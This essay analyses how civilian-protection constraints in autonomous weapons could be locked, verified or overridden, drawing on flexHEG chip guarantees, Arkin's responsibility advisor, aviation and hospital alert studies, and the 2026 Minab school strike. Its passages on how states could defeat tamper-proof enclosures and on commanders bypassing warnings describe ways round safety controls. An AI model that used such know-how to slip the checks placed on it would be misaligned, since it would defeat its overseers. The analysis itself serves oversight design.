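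The precedent of permissive action links supports a lock against the brigade commander much better than one against her government. American leaders wanted the links because they strengthened the leaders' control. A government might lock the limit of ten against its brigades for the same reason, but that gives it no reason to lock the limit against itself.

A coded lock also has a simpler task, because it only has to check whether the code is correct. It needs no information about who is in a building and does not assess whether an authorised launch would be lawful, so a civilian-protection constraint has to do more than copy the lock.

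As the allied case suggests, a country that sells armed drones could keep the keys to their constraints so that the buyer's government could not raise the limit. The buyer might then choose a drone from a country that sells them without such conditions. The selling country could also still raise the limit itself.

### Active shields

In 1987, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed active shields, weapons with built-in constraints that limit or prevent their use for attack. These are closer to a lock against the state that owns them. In its purest form, an active shield can fire only after the enemy has attacked. Patell and Guest develop the idea for a future in which AI gives the United States such an advantage that its rivals consider attacking first. If American weapons could not carry out a first strike, the rivals would have less to fear.

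For this to work, the rivals would have to be confident that the constraint was real and that the United States could not remove it. They would probably need access to the weapons, which armies prefer to keep secret. An inspector checking the brigade's drones would have to confirm that the limit of ten was in the safety processor and that the drone could not drop its warhead without the processor's permission. If someone had rewired the drone to bypass the processor, a signed report of the software version would not reveal it.

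The locked weapons would also have to make up a large enough share of the arsenal. If only 100 of an army's 1,000 drones have the limit, the army can send one of the other 900 to attack the launcher. The limit might still protect civilians if crews use those 100 in towns and keep the others for open country, but the army could change that policy without unlocking any drones.

Neither side should be able to deceive the shield, since its owner might want it to register an attack that never happened and the enemy might want it to miss a real one. A casualty threshold has a similar problem. A commander who wants to strike has an incentive to believe that the building is empty, while the launcher's crew would like it to look full. Patell and Guest add that deception could make agreement harder, because each side would favour conditions that it secretly knew how to fool.

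The owner would also have to avoid building replacements without the constraint. An army that can build a locked drone can usually build an unlocked one, so inspecting its existing weapons would not be enough. Rivals would also need some way to know what its factories were producing.

Patell and Guest think narrower constraints would be easier to agree on and harder to get around by deception. Their example is a Minuteman III, an American long-range nuclear missile, programmed to disable itself if it enters an adversary's airspace. The missile would only have to determine its position, whereas a ban on first strikes would require it to work out who attacked whom.

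The constraints could be useful without being perfect, because rivals would have less reason to attack if defensive strikes were likely to succeed and a first strike was likely to fail. But Patell and Guest describe active shields as speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would currently give up so much sovereignty. Their proposal is also addressed to rival states, which have the power to demand inspections, unlike the residents of the apartment block.

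### Hardware-enabled guarantees

The most detailed plans for a lock that could bind a state are for AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, its version of the separate safety processor. These devices, called flexHEGs, would let rival states check each other's promises, such as a promise not to train a model above a certain size, without seeing each other's secrets. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

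Most of the plans deal with data centres, and military systems get only brief treatment. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a flexHEG inside a drone could confirm which constraints its makers had programmed into it. They call this use more speculative than the others and say that ensuring nobody can swap out the chip in a conflict is "a very difficult problem". Even a perfectly secure chip would not protect civilians if the army could replace it and still fly the drone.

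*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* distinguishes between devices that only report on a drone and devices that enforce rules. With a device that only reports, an army can stop the reports and break its promise at any time, although its rival can do the same in return. Enforcement would give more assurance about future behaviour, but the paper leaves open whether designers can turn commitments about arms into rules that a chip can check, and whether foreign inspectors could confirm that the chip really controls the drone without learning too much about the rest of the weapon.

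The chip may also lack the information to tell whether it is controlling a drone at all, let alone whether the drone is carrying packages or bombs. If a language model controls the drone, one proposal is to train the model to refuse offensive actions and use flexHEGs to verify that training. The work calls this one of its most speculative ideas.

David Dalrymple, who originated the concept, had a more ambitious plan in which the rules on each chip would restrict what later rules could contain. For the brigade, this might mean that no update could raise the limit above ten, whoever signed it. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions most likely could not do this. It would require a bottom layer of software that nobody could update, so the designers would have to get it right the first time. They would also need to define forbidden changes precisely enough for a machine to recognise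 them. Even if this became possible, the people who set the rules might choose not to limit their own power to change them.

The technology was still unfinished in 2026. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne estimated that deployment could take two to four years if the parts were easy to add to existing equipment. If manufacturers had to build them into new chips, those chips might take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in advanced AI development. In February 2026, Patell and Guest wrote that the technology might need "several years". Dalrymple has divided the remaining work into six problems and says they are not all completely solved. Ammann and Dalrymple's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls for a publicly backed research programme to develop the technology.

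Physical security is especially weak when the owner is a state. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, although the cost per device is hard to estimate. An army also keeps its weapons for years in its own workshops. For the foreseeable future, a technical lock cannot reliably stop a determined state from removing a constraint, but it can make removal slower and more expensive, and perhaps visible to others.

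### A lock also prevents repairs

Suppose the engineers solve all these problems, and nobody can change the brigade's software. Its no-strike list contains the hospitals that existed when the war began. A year later, an aid organisation opens a field hospital in a warehouse. Nobody can add it to the list, so the system will never treat it as protected.

The rule itself might also be faulty. For example, a programmer might have written it to count a blank casualty estimate as zero, so that every strike without an estimate passes the limit of ten. The lock that prevents a general from raising the limit to thirty also prevents the programmer from fixing the error, because both changes alter protected code and the device cannot generally distinguish changes that would help civilians from those that would not.

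Petrie and Aarne encounter the same difficulty with AI chips. A device that can never accept certain updates needs a part that nobody can modify. If someone finds a security flaw in that part, its makers cannot force users to adopt a fix. Patell and Guest similarly point out that technology for locking in the behaviour of future AI systems could preserve badly chosen or malicious principles. For example, if officials locked in a casualty limit of twenty during the first angry days of a war, calmer officials could not lower it later.

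One compromise is a lock that works in only one direction. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a "ratchet" under which rules for AI chips can only become more permissive, which protects the chips' owners from abusive restrictions. A protective constraint would need the opposite. If C is the casualty limit and N is the no-strike list, the device would accept an update only when

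C_new ≤ C_old and N_new ⊇ N_old

The limit could only be lowered, and places could only be added to the list. Staff could therefore add the field hospital immediately, but the general could not raise the limit to thirty.

But mistakes that make the system too strict would become permanent. If a clerk typed 1 instead of 10, the limit would stay at 1. A school that the enemy had turned into a barracks would stay on the list even after it had lost its legal protection. Each such mistake would give commanders more reason to bypass the system.

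The ratchet also works only for things that a machine can easily compare, such as numbers and lists. To approve the repair of the blank-estimate fault, the device would have to verify that the new program blocks every strike that the old one blocked. No automatic method can do this for all programs. Engineers could write the rules in a much simpler language that allows such comparisons, but they would then have to express the constraint in it.

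Another compromise is to lock the rule for a fixed period. Petrie and colleagues describe "binding commitments", in which an owner puts its chips under a rule that it cannot revoke until the period ends, and can prove this to others. The ministry could lock the limit of ten for three months at a time. A lock of that length would outlast the first hours of a war like the one in Gaza, which is when the Israeli high command raised its standard limit to twenty. But if the rule contained the blank-estimate fault, the brigade might have to use the faulty software for up to three months or stop using it. A one-week commitment would allow quicker repairs, but the general would then have to wait at most a week to change the limit.

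### Locking the rule but not the data

Designers can avoid part of this conflict by separating the rule from the facts it uses. The locked rule might be "block any strike within 200 metres of a place on the no-strike list", while the list can still be updated. Petrie and Aarne propose something similar for AI chips, where changing settings within an approved range could require fewer signatures than replacing the whole system. For the brigade, two of the five keyholders might be allowed to set any limit from zero to ten, while a higher limit or a change to the code would require four.

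The people who can edit the open data have much of the power that the lock was supposed to remove. If someone halves the population figure for the apartment block, the estimate falls from fourteen to seven and the strike passes without any change to the limit of ten. The edit may be correct, because half the town may have fled. Deleting a hospital from the list would have a similar effect, and might also be correct if the hospital had moved.

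The data therefore needs its own protection, which can be stricter for changes that loosen the constraint. Any authorised officer in the brigade might be able to add a hospital or raise a population figure immediately, but removing a hospital or lowering a figure could require three of the five keys. The stricter check is for removals because a mistaken one could kill patients before anyone noticed, while a mistaken addition would block strikes until the keyholders corrected it.

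This works only if someone handles the removals promptly. Otherwise the list fills up with hospitals that have moved and schools that no longer exist, and soldiers stop taking the blocks seriously. Attestation could help if the signed reports identify the versions of the list and tables as well as the software. Headquarters could then see from the reports that a brigade was still using the March list, but not whether the latest list was accurate.

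Some facts, such as whether the residents have left, change too quickly for this procedure. If three keyholders have to approve the patrol's report that they have left, it will probably arrive too late to affect the decision. But if the commander can enter the report herself, she can get past the locked limit with information that may be wrong. The designer could also require recent drone video, but someone would still have to decide whether it showed the right building and whether anyone was inside.

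## What is lost if nobody can override, and what happens when people can?

A limit of ten that nobody can override will sometimes stop a strike on an empty building, and the launcher can then be used to hit the town again. The case for such a limit depends on whether people who could override it would make worse mistakes.

### The case against an absolute block

The most obvious objection is that the block may rest on a factual mistake. Suppose the commander puts the chance that the patrol is right at 80 percent. If she strikes and the patrol is wrong, fourteen civilians die, so the expected toll of striking is 0.2 × 14 = 2.8 deaths. If she holds fire, there is a 50 percent chance that the launcher fires again and kills ten people in the town, for an expected toll of 5 deaths. On these invented figures, the block increases expected civilian deaths. Striking is the better choice only if the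 chance that the patrol is right is above 1 − 5/14, or about 64 percent.

But the 80 percent is the judgement of someone who has twenty minutes and wants the launcher gone. If patrol reports that commanders consider 80 percent likely to be true are right only half the time, each override causes seven expected deaths to prevent five. An army could test its commanders' judgement by checking such reports afterwards. Without that check, neither side of the argument has much evidence.

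Troops under fire are a harder case. A squad pinned down by a machine gun in an occupied house may call for a drone strike, and a block at eleven expected civilian deaths would leave it without help. Few armies would accept that, and soldiers left without help once will look for a weapon without the constraint. Self-defence doesn't suspend the rules of distinction and proportionality, so expected civilian deaths can still make the strike unlawful. With an exception for self-defence, the block would still cover most strikes that targeting software proposes, but the exception would invite the exaggerated claims of imminent danger that Margulies describes.

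An enemy who learns the rule can also exploit it. A launcher crew that knows about the limit of ten can park beside a building with eleven people in it. The law protects the crew less than the software does. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I forbids using civilians as shields, and those civilians keep their protection, but a commander may still attack if the expected harm to them isn't excessive. A hardcoded ban on attacking hospitals would protect rockets stored in a hospital basement, even after the enemy had ignored a warning and the hospital had lost its legal protection. The enemy could also protect an ammunition truck by painting a red cross on it if the software ruled out attacks on anything with that marking.

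An army can keep the limit secret, but the enemy may work it out by seeing which launchers survive, and secrecy makes it harder to prove to others that the limit exists. A better reply is that enemies already hide among civilians under existing law. Only the extra hiding that a fixed limit encourages counts against the block, and nobody seems to have measured that. Allowing overrides would not necessarily stop enemies from hiding among civilians either, and the people used as shields would be the ones harmed.

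The law also contains absolute rules, which no military advantage can justify breaking. The Protocol forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, indiscriminate attacks, reprisals against civilians, orders that there be no survivors, and attacks on soldiers who have surrendered. Blocking these acts prevents no lawful action, provided the machine has classified the scene correctly. But it could misjudge, for example, whether a soldier is surrendering. A commander who wants to override such a block will usually argue that the machine has made this kind of mistake.

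The casualty threshold is different, because a strike expected to kill fourteen people can be lawful even if the estimate is accurate. So a designer could let people correct the facts behind an absolute prohibition without letting them lift the prohibition. This power is narrower than a general override, but it still depends on someone getting the facts right.

### Stopping a strike and forcing one

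Article 57(2)(b) of the Protocol requires people to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. They can do this only if they can stop the system, so a negative override has to remain whatever else a designer locks. Senator Schiff's bill would similarly require that operators be able to activate, terminate or disable a system, according to Just Security.

The Protocol contains no matching duty to attack, so a commander who never fires at the launcher breaks none of its rules on attacks. Article 58 does require each side to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations, as far as feasible. But an army can meet that duty with shelters, warnings or evacuation, so the duty doesn't create a right to this strike.

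A better argument for positive override comes from the attacker's duty to choose the means that cause the least civilian harm. Suppose the software blocks a drone with a small warhead, and the only other weapon in range is a howitzer with no constraint. If the commander is going to attack anyway, letting her use the drone would spare lives. But the law doesn't require her to fire the howitzer, and may forbid it.

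If an operator wrongly stops a strike, the brigade may get another chance to destroy the launcher, though the town may suffer in the meantime. A strike that a commander wrongly forces can't be undone. This is a reason to let any one operator stop a strike immediately and to make forcing one slower, perhaps by requiring a second approver.

The power to stop an attack also has to work in practice. A missile that turns away must come down somewhere, so planners need to choose an empty place for it before launch. A loitering munition that has lost its radio link can't receive an order to abort, so it needs a rule for aborting on its own. The stop command should not require any of the keys that protect the casualty limit, because a fault in the key check could then keep the weapon flying at its target.

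### Limits that pilots can and cannot exceed

Aircraft designers have faced a similar choice for decades. The Airbus A320 has hard limits. In normal operation, its computers will not bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees or pull more than 2.5 times the force of gravity, however hard the pilot moves the stick. The Boeing 777 has soft limits, so the control wheel resists past 35 degrees of bank, but a pilot who keeps pushing can go further. Both makers have good safety records, but their fleets differ in too many other ways to tell from accident rates which approach is safer.

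Hard limits can fail when the data is wrong. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes a Qantas Airbus A330 flight in October 2008 on which one of three data units sent false readings of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The flight computers twice pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. The sudden drops injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the twelve crew. The bureau found no other such dive caused by this design flaw in more than 28 million flight hours.

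Very few mistakes in 28 million hours would be a strong argument for a hard limit in any field. The brigade's software has nothing like that record, and its inputs are far worse. The estimate for the apartment block comes from a population table, while an aircraft measures its own speed and attitude with several instruments that nobody is trying to fool.

The Boeing 737 MAX accidents, by contrast, concern a crew's ability to stop the machine. Boeing had added software, called MCAS, that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it on a Lion Air flight. The crew countered it more than twenty times before they lost control, and 189 people died. In March 2019, it activated on an Ethiopian Airlines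 flight, and 157 people died.

The Ethiopian crew cut power to the system, as Boeing had instructed after the first crash, but by then the aircraft was going too fast for them to turn the tail surface back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares readings from two sensors, activates once for each event and never pushes harder than the pilots can pull.

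This lesson applies well to autonomous weapons, because MCAS took actions that people needed to stop. Both aircraft had a cut-off switch, which an inspector with a checklist would have found, but it didn't prevent the crashes because the crews had too little knowledge, time or strength to use it. An operator supervising thirty drones could be in the same position. The accidents provide less support for positive override, since a system that withholds fire doesn't attack anyone when it malfunctions.

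A more encouraging example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it. Its designers' first aim was to do no harm, their second was not to impede the pilot, and their third was to avoid collisions, so the system waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited it with saving more than ten pilots, including a student who had passed out in a turn.

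Pilots have little reason to switch off a system that automatically prevents ground collisions, because it rarely interrupts them and they never want to hit the ground. A casualty limit, however, blocks actions the commander wants to take, and she won't be among those harmed if she is wrong. Designers can still give commanders less reason to override the limit by keeping blocks rare and reserving them for cases where an attentive officer would nearly always stop too.

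### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

Hospitals have much more data on what happens when warnings are frequent. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software may warn of an allergy, a dangerous combination or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of safety alerts.

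A high override rate doesn't show that the clinicians were wrong. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 alerts over three years, of which clinicians overrode 52.6 percent. The researchers checked a sample of the overrides against patients' records and judged 53 percent appropriate, but that share varied widely by type of alert. Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney-function alerts at nearly the same rate, 77 and 78 percent, yet 92 percent of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with only 12 percent of the kidney-function overrides.

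Making an alert harder to dismiss has drawbacks too. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians. The alert warned against prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can make it cause dangerous bleeding. Clinicians gave up the order after 57 percent of near-hard-stop alerts, against 13.5 percent in the comparison group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

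The trial shows fairly exactly what the brigade would face. A hard stop changes behaviour far more than a warning does, but it also stops some actions that should go ahead. The balance could be different in combat. A doctor can usually telephone a pharmacist, and sees the patient again the next day. Commanders often learn nothing about the people they hit, so they have less chance to notice a mistaken override. The comparison with a doctor who clicks through dozens of alerts a day fits a headquarters that goes through 1,000 targets in 24 hours much better than a commander who approves one strike a week.

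### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab while children were inside. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, in an assessment updated in October. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and some reports add 14 adults to that figure.

The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, which was a lawful target, and its building had once been part of that base. Air Force Times cites satellite images showing that a wall went up between them sometime from 2013 to 2016. The school had its own website and was active on social media. According to Amnesty International (2026), the attack directly hit the school and twelve other structures in the compound next door.

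The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Investigators identified fragments of a Tomahawk at the site, and ProPublica notes that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report from March that the US military's preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible and attributed the attack to outdated targeting data. President Trump at first blamed Iran. The government has still not formally accepted responsibility, though the head of Central Command said the attack "correlated" with American strikes.

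A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. According to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a missile aimed at the base that missed. The White House rejected the findings. Those who targeted the building may still have been mistaken about what it was, and reporting on the intelligence suggests they were.

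Three anonymous sources told CNN in July that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two of them attributed the decision to "expediency" during a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the warnings were part of the software staff used to prepare targets. A separate surveillance tool had picked up the change at the site, but the finding never reached the target database. The bypassing the sources describe resembles a doctor dismissing an alert more than a switch to another weapon. The warnings didn't block anything, so the commanders carried on in the same system.

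No public evidence shows that an AI error caused the strike, but AI probably had a part in it. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on people involved in the internal review. They said that military records still listed the school as a Guard facility and that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much and that no civilian-harm specialists assessed the site. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, had earlier reported that former officials and others familiar with the campaign thought people were at fault. The two accounts are consistent if Maven passed on a false record and people approved the target without checking it again.

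The official findings could change this picture, but the Pentagon has been slow to release them. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April. By early July the military had not ordered the full intelligence review that, Cohen's sources say, almost always follows a notable strike. One official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold the report until after the November elections. On 23 October EconoTimes reported that the Pentagon had still not announced a release date.

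### Which constraint could have prevented it?

Most of the constraints described so far would have let the strike through, because they would have relied on the same false record.

| Constraint | Would it have stopped the strike? |
|---|---|
| A ban on attacking schools, or a no-strike list | Not while the records called the building a Guard facility |
| A limit of ten expected deaths | Probably not, since the estimate depends on what the building is thought to be |
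| A minimum confidence of 95 percent | Probably not, if the software treated the record as reliable |
| A maximum age for the intelligence | Yes, if nobody could dismiss it and someone then looked properly |
| A comparison with public maps and websites | Probably, if a mismatch blocked the strike until someone resolved it |

The maximum age is the most interesting, because the software apparently already had a warning of that kind. A hard version would have kept any target off the strike list until an analyst had checked it against recent images. The usual objections to an absolute block are weak here, because no one was firing from the school, no troops needed rescuing, and the block would have ended as soon as the check was done.

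The remaining objection is that checking targets takes time. Common Dreams cites the law professor Adil Haque, who noted that the intelligence on many of the targets was more than ten years old. If each check takes half an hour, 1,000 targets need 500 hours of work, or ten hours each for fifty analysts. That is a serious burden on the first day of a war but a modest one in the weeks before it, and the United States chose when this war began. A block could still fail if analysts under pressure entered a new date without studying the new image. The system could require them to mark what each building is now used for, but they could fill that in without looking carefully too.

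A comparison with public data would have tested the record itself. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts want automated checks against services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any anomaly. A working website for a primary school at the coordinates of a naval base would be such an anomaly. Public data has gaps, and an enemy could invent a school online, so a mismatch is a better reason to pause a strike than to forbid it permanently.

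Central Command has since moved in this direction. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, citing Bloomberg, says Maven now flags inconsistencies in the intelligence and helps analysts judge whether a building is civilian, and staff review planned targets more thoroughly before a strike. Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases itself. If commanders can dismiss the new flags as easily as the old warnings, the improvement will depend on commanders being less rushed than before.

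Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI* traces the problem to an earlier stage, data collection. It argues that armies collect enormous amounts of data about their enemies and comparatively little about civilians, and that the Pentagon has no programme for AI tools that would protect civilians. Its suggestions include no-strike lists that update as conditions change. Even the simplest constraint in the table, a ban on striking schools, would have stopped the strike if the data had identified the target as a school.

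### When overriding becomes routine

People get into the habit of overriding when most blocks are wrong, when stopping has worse consequences for them than carrying on, and when they seldom hear about the overrides that went badly. All three conditions can exist in a headquarters in the first week of a war.

A high success rate can hide the habit of overriding blocks without reading them. Suppose the brigade's software blocks 1,000 strikes, 900 of which would have been acceptable. One commander has this habit and overrides 95 percent of all blocks. She is right in 855 of her 950 overrides, or 90 percent. Another reads each block and overrides 95 percent of the mistaken ones but only 20 percent of the justified ones. He is right in 855 of his 875 overrides, or about 98 percent. Their success rates differ by only about 8 percentage points, but she let through 95 of the 100 unacceptable strikes,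 while he let through 20.

A designer should therefore compare how often people override justified blocks with how often they override mistaken ones. If the rates are similar, as they are for the first commander, nobody is using the information in the block. To make this comparison, someone has to find out afterwards which blocks were justified. Investigators could examine a random sample, as Nanji's team did with patients' records, though the evidence would be harder to get in a war.

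Training exercises provide an easier test. Airport security systems sometimes insert fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags to see whether screeners notice them. An army could do the same with an invented target file, disconnected from any weapon, in which an old record lists the site as a barracks and a recent image shows a playground. If most officers override the system's block on the strike, the block is not protecting anyone.

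Other signs appear sooner if the system records overrides. If checking a building takes at least ten minutes and most overrides arrive within one minute, people are skipping the check. Hundreds of overrides with identical reasons suggest the same, as do dozens of old files given a new date in the same minute. The designer could set an alarm for these patterns that goes to someone who isn't responsible for meeting the strike schedule.

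If the alarm goes off because most of the blocks are mistaken, the army should repair or remove the constraint, since making it harder to override would only teach soldiers to go around it. If most of the blocks are justified, the army should make overriding harder. Either way, the alarm has to come early enough to act on. In the Iran campaign, commanders reportedly dismissed the warnings while preparing the target list, so a count of the dismissals could have reached a senior officer before the first missile was launched.

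## Does requiring a second person make an override safer?

Two-person authorisation requires two authorised people to consent separately to an action. It could stop a bad override before the strike, whereas an alarm about careless overrides goes off only after some of them have happened. Its effectiveness depends on whether the second person would catch the first person's mistakes.

### Arkin's responsibility advisor

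Arkin's team designed the responsibility advisor, a companion to the ethical governor that handles overrides. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, describes what happens when an operator wants to fire after the governor has refused.

In the brigade, the screen would list every constraint that the strike on the launcher violates, here only the limit of ten, and show why the system blocked it. The operator could call up more detail, including the text of the relevant law and experts' opinions on similar cases. He would then tick off each constraint to confirm that he understood what he was setting aside. Next, two people would each send a coded authorisation. The messages would have to arrive in the right order, and neither could come from the weapon. Once the system had accepted both, it would immediately notify higher authorities and military lawyers.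 If the strike still violated a constraint at the moment of firing, the first pull of the trigger would only bring up another warning, and the second would fire the weapon.

Arkin told *Communications of the ACM* for its article "Ethical Robots" that the message to the lawyers "hopefully would discourage soldiers from making illegal engagements". One operator can stop the weapon immediately from the console without any of these steps.

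The design combines the governor's permission, G, with the operator's override, V, using the "exclusive or" function:

fire = G ⊕ V

The result is true when exactly one of the two is true, so an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Taken literally, this formula is dangerous if the override stays on while the governor's answer changes. Suppose the governor permits a strike and the operator presses stop. Then an ambulance drives up and the governor withdraws its permission. G is now false and V is still true, so the operator's stop has become permission to fire. Separate signals would avoid this:

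fire = (G or P) and not N

The positive override, P, becomes true only when both people have sent their codes, but anyone at the console can set the negative override, N.

Arkin and his colleagues suggested that it might be wise to omit a positive override, so that the system could err only by not firing. They would reserve any such override for what the philosopher Michael Walzer calls an "imminent catastrophe", when a leader may feel compelled to break the laws of war. Their caution applies less directly to the brigade's limit of ten, which can also block lawful strikes.

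They had built only part of the advisor. To test it, an experimenter posed as an inexperienced user and checked that the program displayed the right duties and prohibitions in two scenarios: the funeral in the cemetery, and one from a video of an American helicopter crew receiving an order to kill a wounded man. The test did not cover whether a second approver stops bad overrides.

### What the nuclear two-person rule prevents

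The best-known precedent is the American rule that nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task. In the underground capsules that control Minuteman missiles, the switches are too far apart for one officer to turn all the keys.

The two-person rule guards against one person who is deranged, bribed or careless. It suits that purpose because the second person only has to notice that a colleague is opening the wrong panel, or that the code in a launch order doesn't match the one in the safe. He doesn't have to decide whether the order is wise. The president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him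 from the course and later discharged him.

A similar two-person rule for the brigade would stop a rogue operator or someone who had stolen the commander's code. It would do less to prevent an honest mistake, because checking codes would not help the second approver judge whether the patrol had looked at the right building.

### The arithmetic of two reviewers

Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves 10 percent of unjustified requests and correctly approves 90 percent of justified ones. If both must agree and they decide independently, they approve 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the unjustified requests. But they also approve only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the justified ones. If the second reviewer simply copies the first half the time, the share of unjustified requests that get through is

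0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%

| Who must approve | Unjustified requests approved, out of 100 | Justified requests approved, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10 | 90 |
| Two independent reviewers | 1 | 81 |
| Two reviewers, one copying half the time | 5.5 | 85.5 |

The value of the extra reviewer also depends on how many requests deserve approval. If 900 of 1,000 requests are justified, adding an independent reviewer prevents 9 unjustified strikes and blocks 81 justified ones. If only 500 are justified, it prevents 45 unjustified strikes and blocks 45 justified ones.

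With these error rates, a yes from one reviewer and a no from the other cancel out, so the request is as likely to be justified as it was before the reviews. In the earlier example of the launcher, striking reduced expected deaths only if the chance that the building was empty was above about 64 percent. Refusing whenever the reviewers disagree therefore leads to more deaths on average if 80 percent of such requests are justified, but fewer if 50 percent are. This calculation gives equal weight to civilians the brigade kills and civilians the enemy's launcher kills, which many people would dispute.

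Two reviewers can also make the same mistake without copying each other. Suppose one in ten unjustified requests rests on an old record that lists a school as a barracks, and reviewers catch every other kind of error. One reviewer would then wrongly approve 10 percent of unjustified requests, and adding a second reviewer, or even four more, would not lower that rate. Larry Lewis, the former adviser on civilian casualties, told O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that such casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". A second reviewer who reads the same record is unlikely to challenge it.

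### How independent are second checks?

Hospitals have studied this question because many require two nurses to check certain drugs. Westbrook, Li and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, 2021). The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses, but nurses checked independently for only 36 of them, or 1 percent. For 92.5 percent of the 3,563, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check, such as the dose she had already worked out.

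When the rules required a double check, doses that received one were not significantly less likely to contain an error, but errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check without a rule. Nurses may have taken more care when the check was their own idea, but the study was observational, so other differences between the doses could also explain the result.

A small randomised trial suggests that a second nurse can help catch errors. Douglass and colleagues (2018) planted two errors in a simulator exercise with 43 pairs of nurses. The nurses noticed a wrong vial 54 percent of the time with a single check and every time with a double check. A wrong dose was harder to spot, and they noticed it 9 percent of the time with a single check and only 33 percent with a double check.

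In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots intercepted two helicopters over northern Iraq. The lead pilot identified them as Iraqi and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two", which he later said meant that he saw two helicopters, but the lead pilot took it as confirmation. They shot down both helicopters, which belonged to the US Army, and killed all 26 people on board. Requiring a second approver to type what he sees, rather than just agree, would make such a misunderstanding less likely.

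The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra safeguards can make a system less safe. An added part can interact with the others and cause new kinds of failure. People may take less care because they expect someone else to catch mistakes, or take bigger risks because the system seems safer. In the arithmetic above, if having a colleague makes each reviewer approve 35 percent of unjustified requests instead of 10 percent, about 12 percent get past both, more than one careful reviewer would approve alone.

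In August 2007, US Air Force airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles carrying live nuclear warheads onto a bomber. Several crews had a duty to check the missiles, but none caught the mistake. The bomber's navigator checked only the missiles under the other wing, which carried dummy warheads. The aircraft flew to Louisiana, and about a day and a half passed before anyone realised that the live warheads were missing.

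Software can also lead two reviewers to the same wrong answer through automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice despite evidence against it. If the software that proposed the target also summarises the evidence for both reviewers, they may both accept an error in the summary. The bias might also protect civilians during an override, since the same software has just refused the strike.

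*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were prone to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found participants from the US Military Academy less susceptible to automation bias than the general public. This is encouraging for armies that train their reviewers, although an experiment can't reproduce the pressure of war. According to the study, standing procedures can also cause the same errors if they require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

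### When one approver commands the other

Arkin and his colleagues recommended that the two codes come from two people, "ideally the operator and his immediate superior". In the brigade, the operator's superior may be the commander who wants the strike. If so, she would send one code and tell a subordinate to send the other, and the second code would not reflect a separate judgement about the strike.

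Airlines have long had trouble getting junior pilots to challenge captains. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major accidents in which the crew's actions played a part. In 31 of them, a crew member failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's error. The captain was flying in more than 80 percent of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually share the flying about equally. Rank may not explain all of that imbalance, because captains probably take more of the difficult landings.

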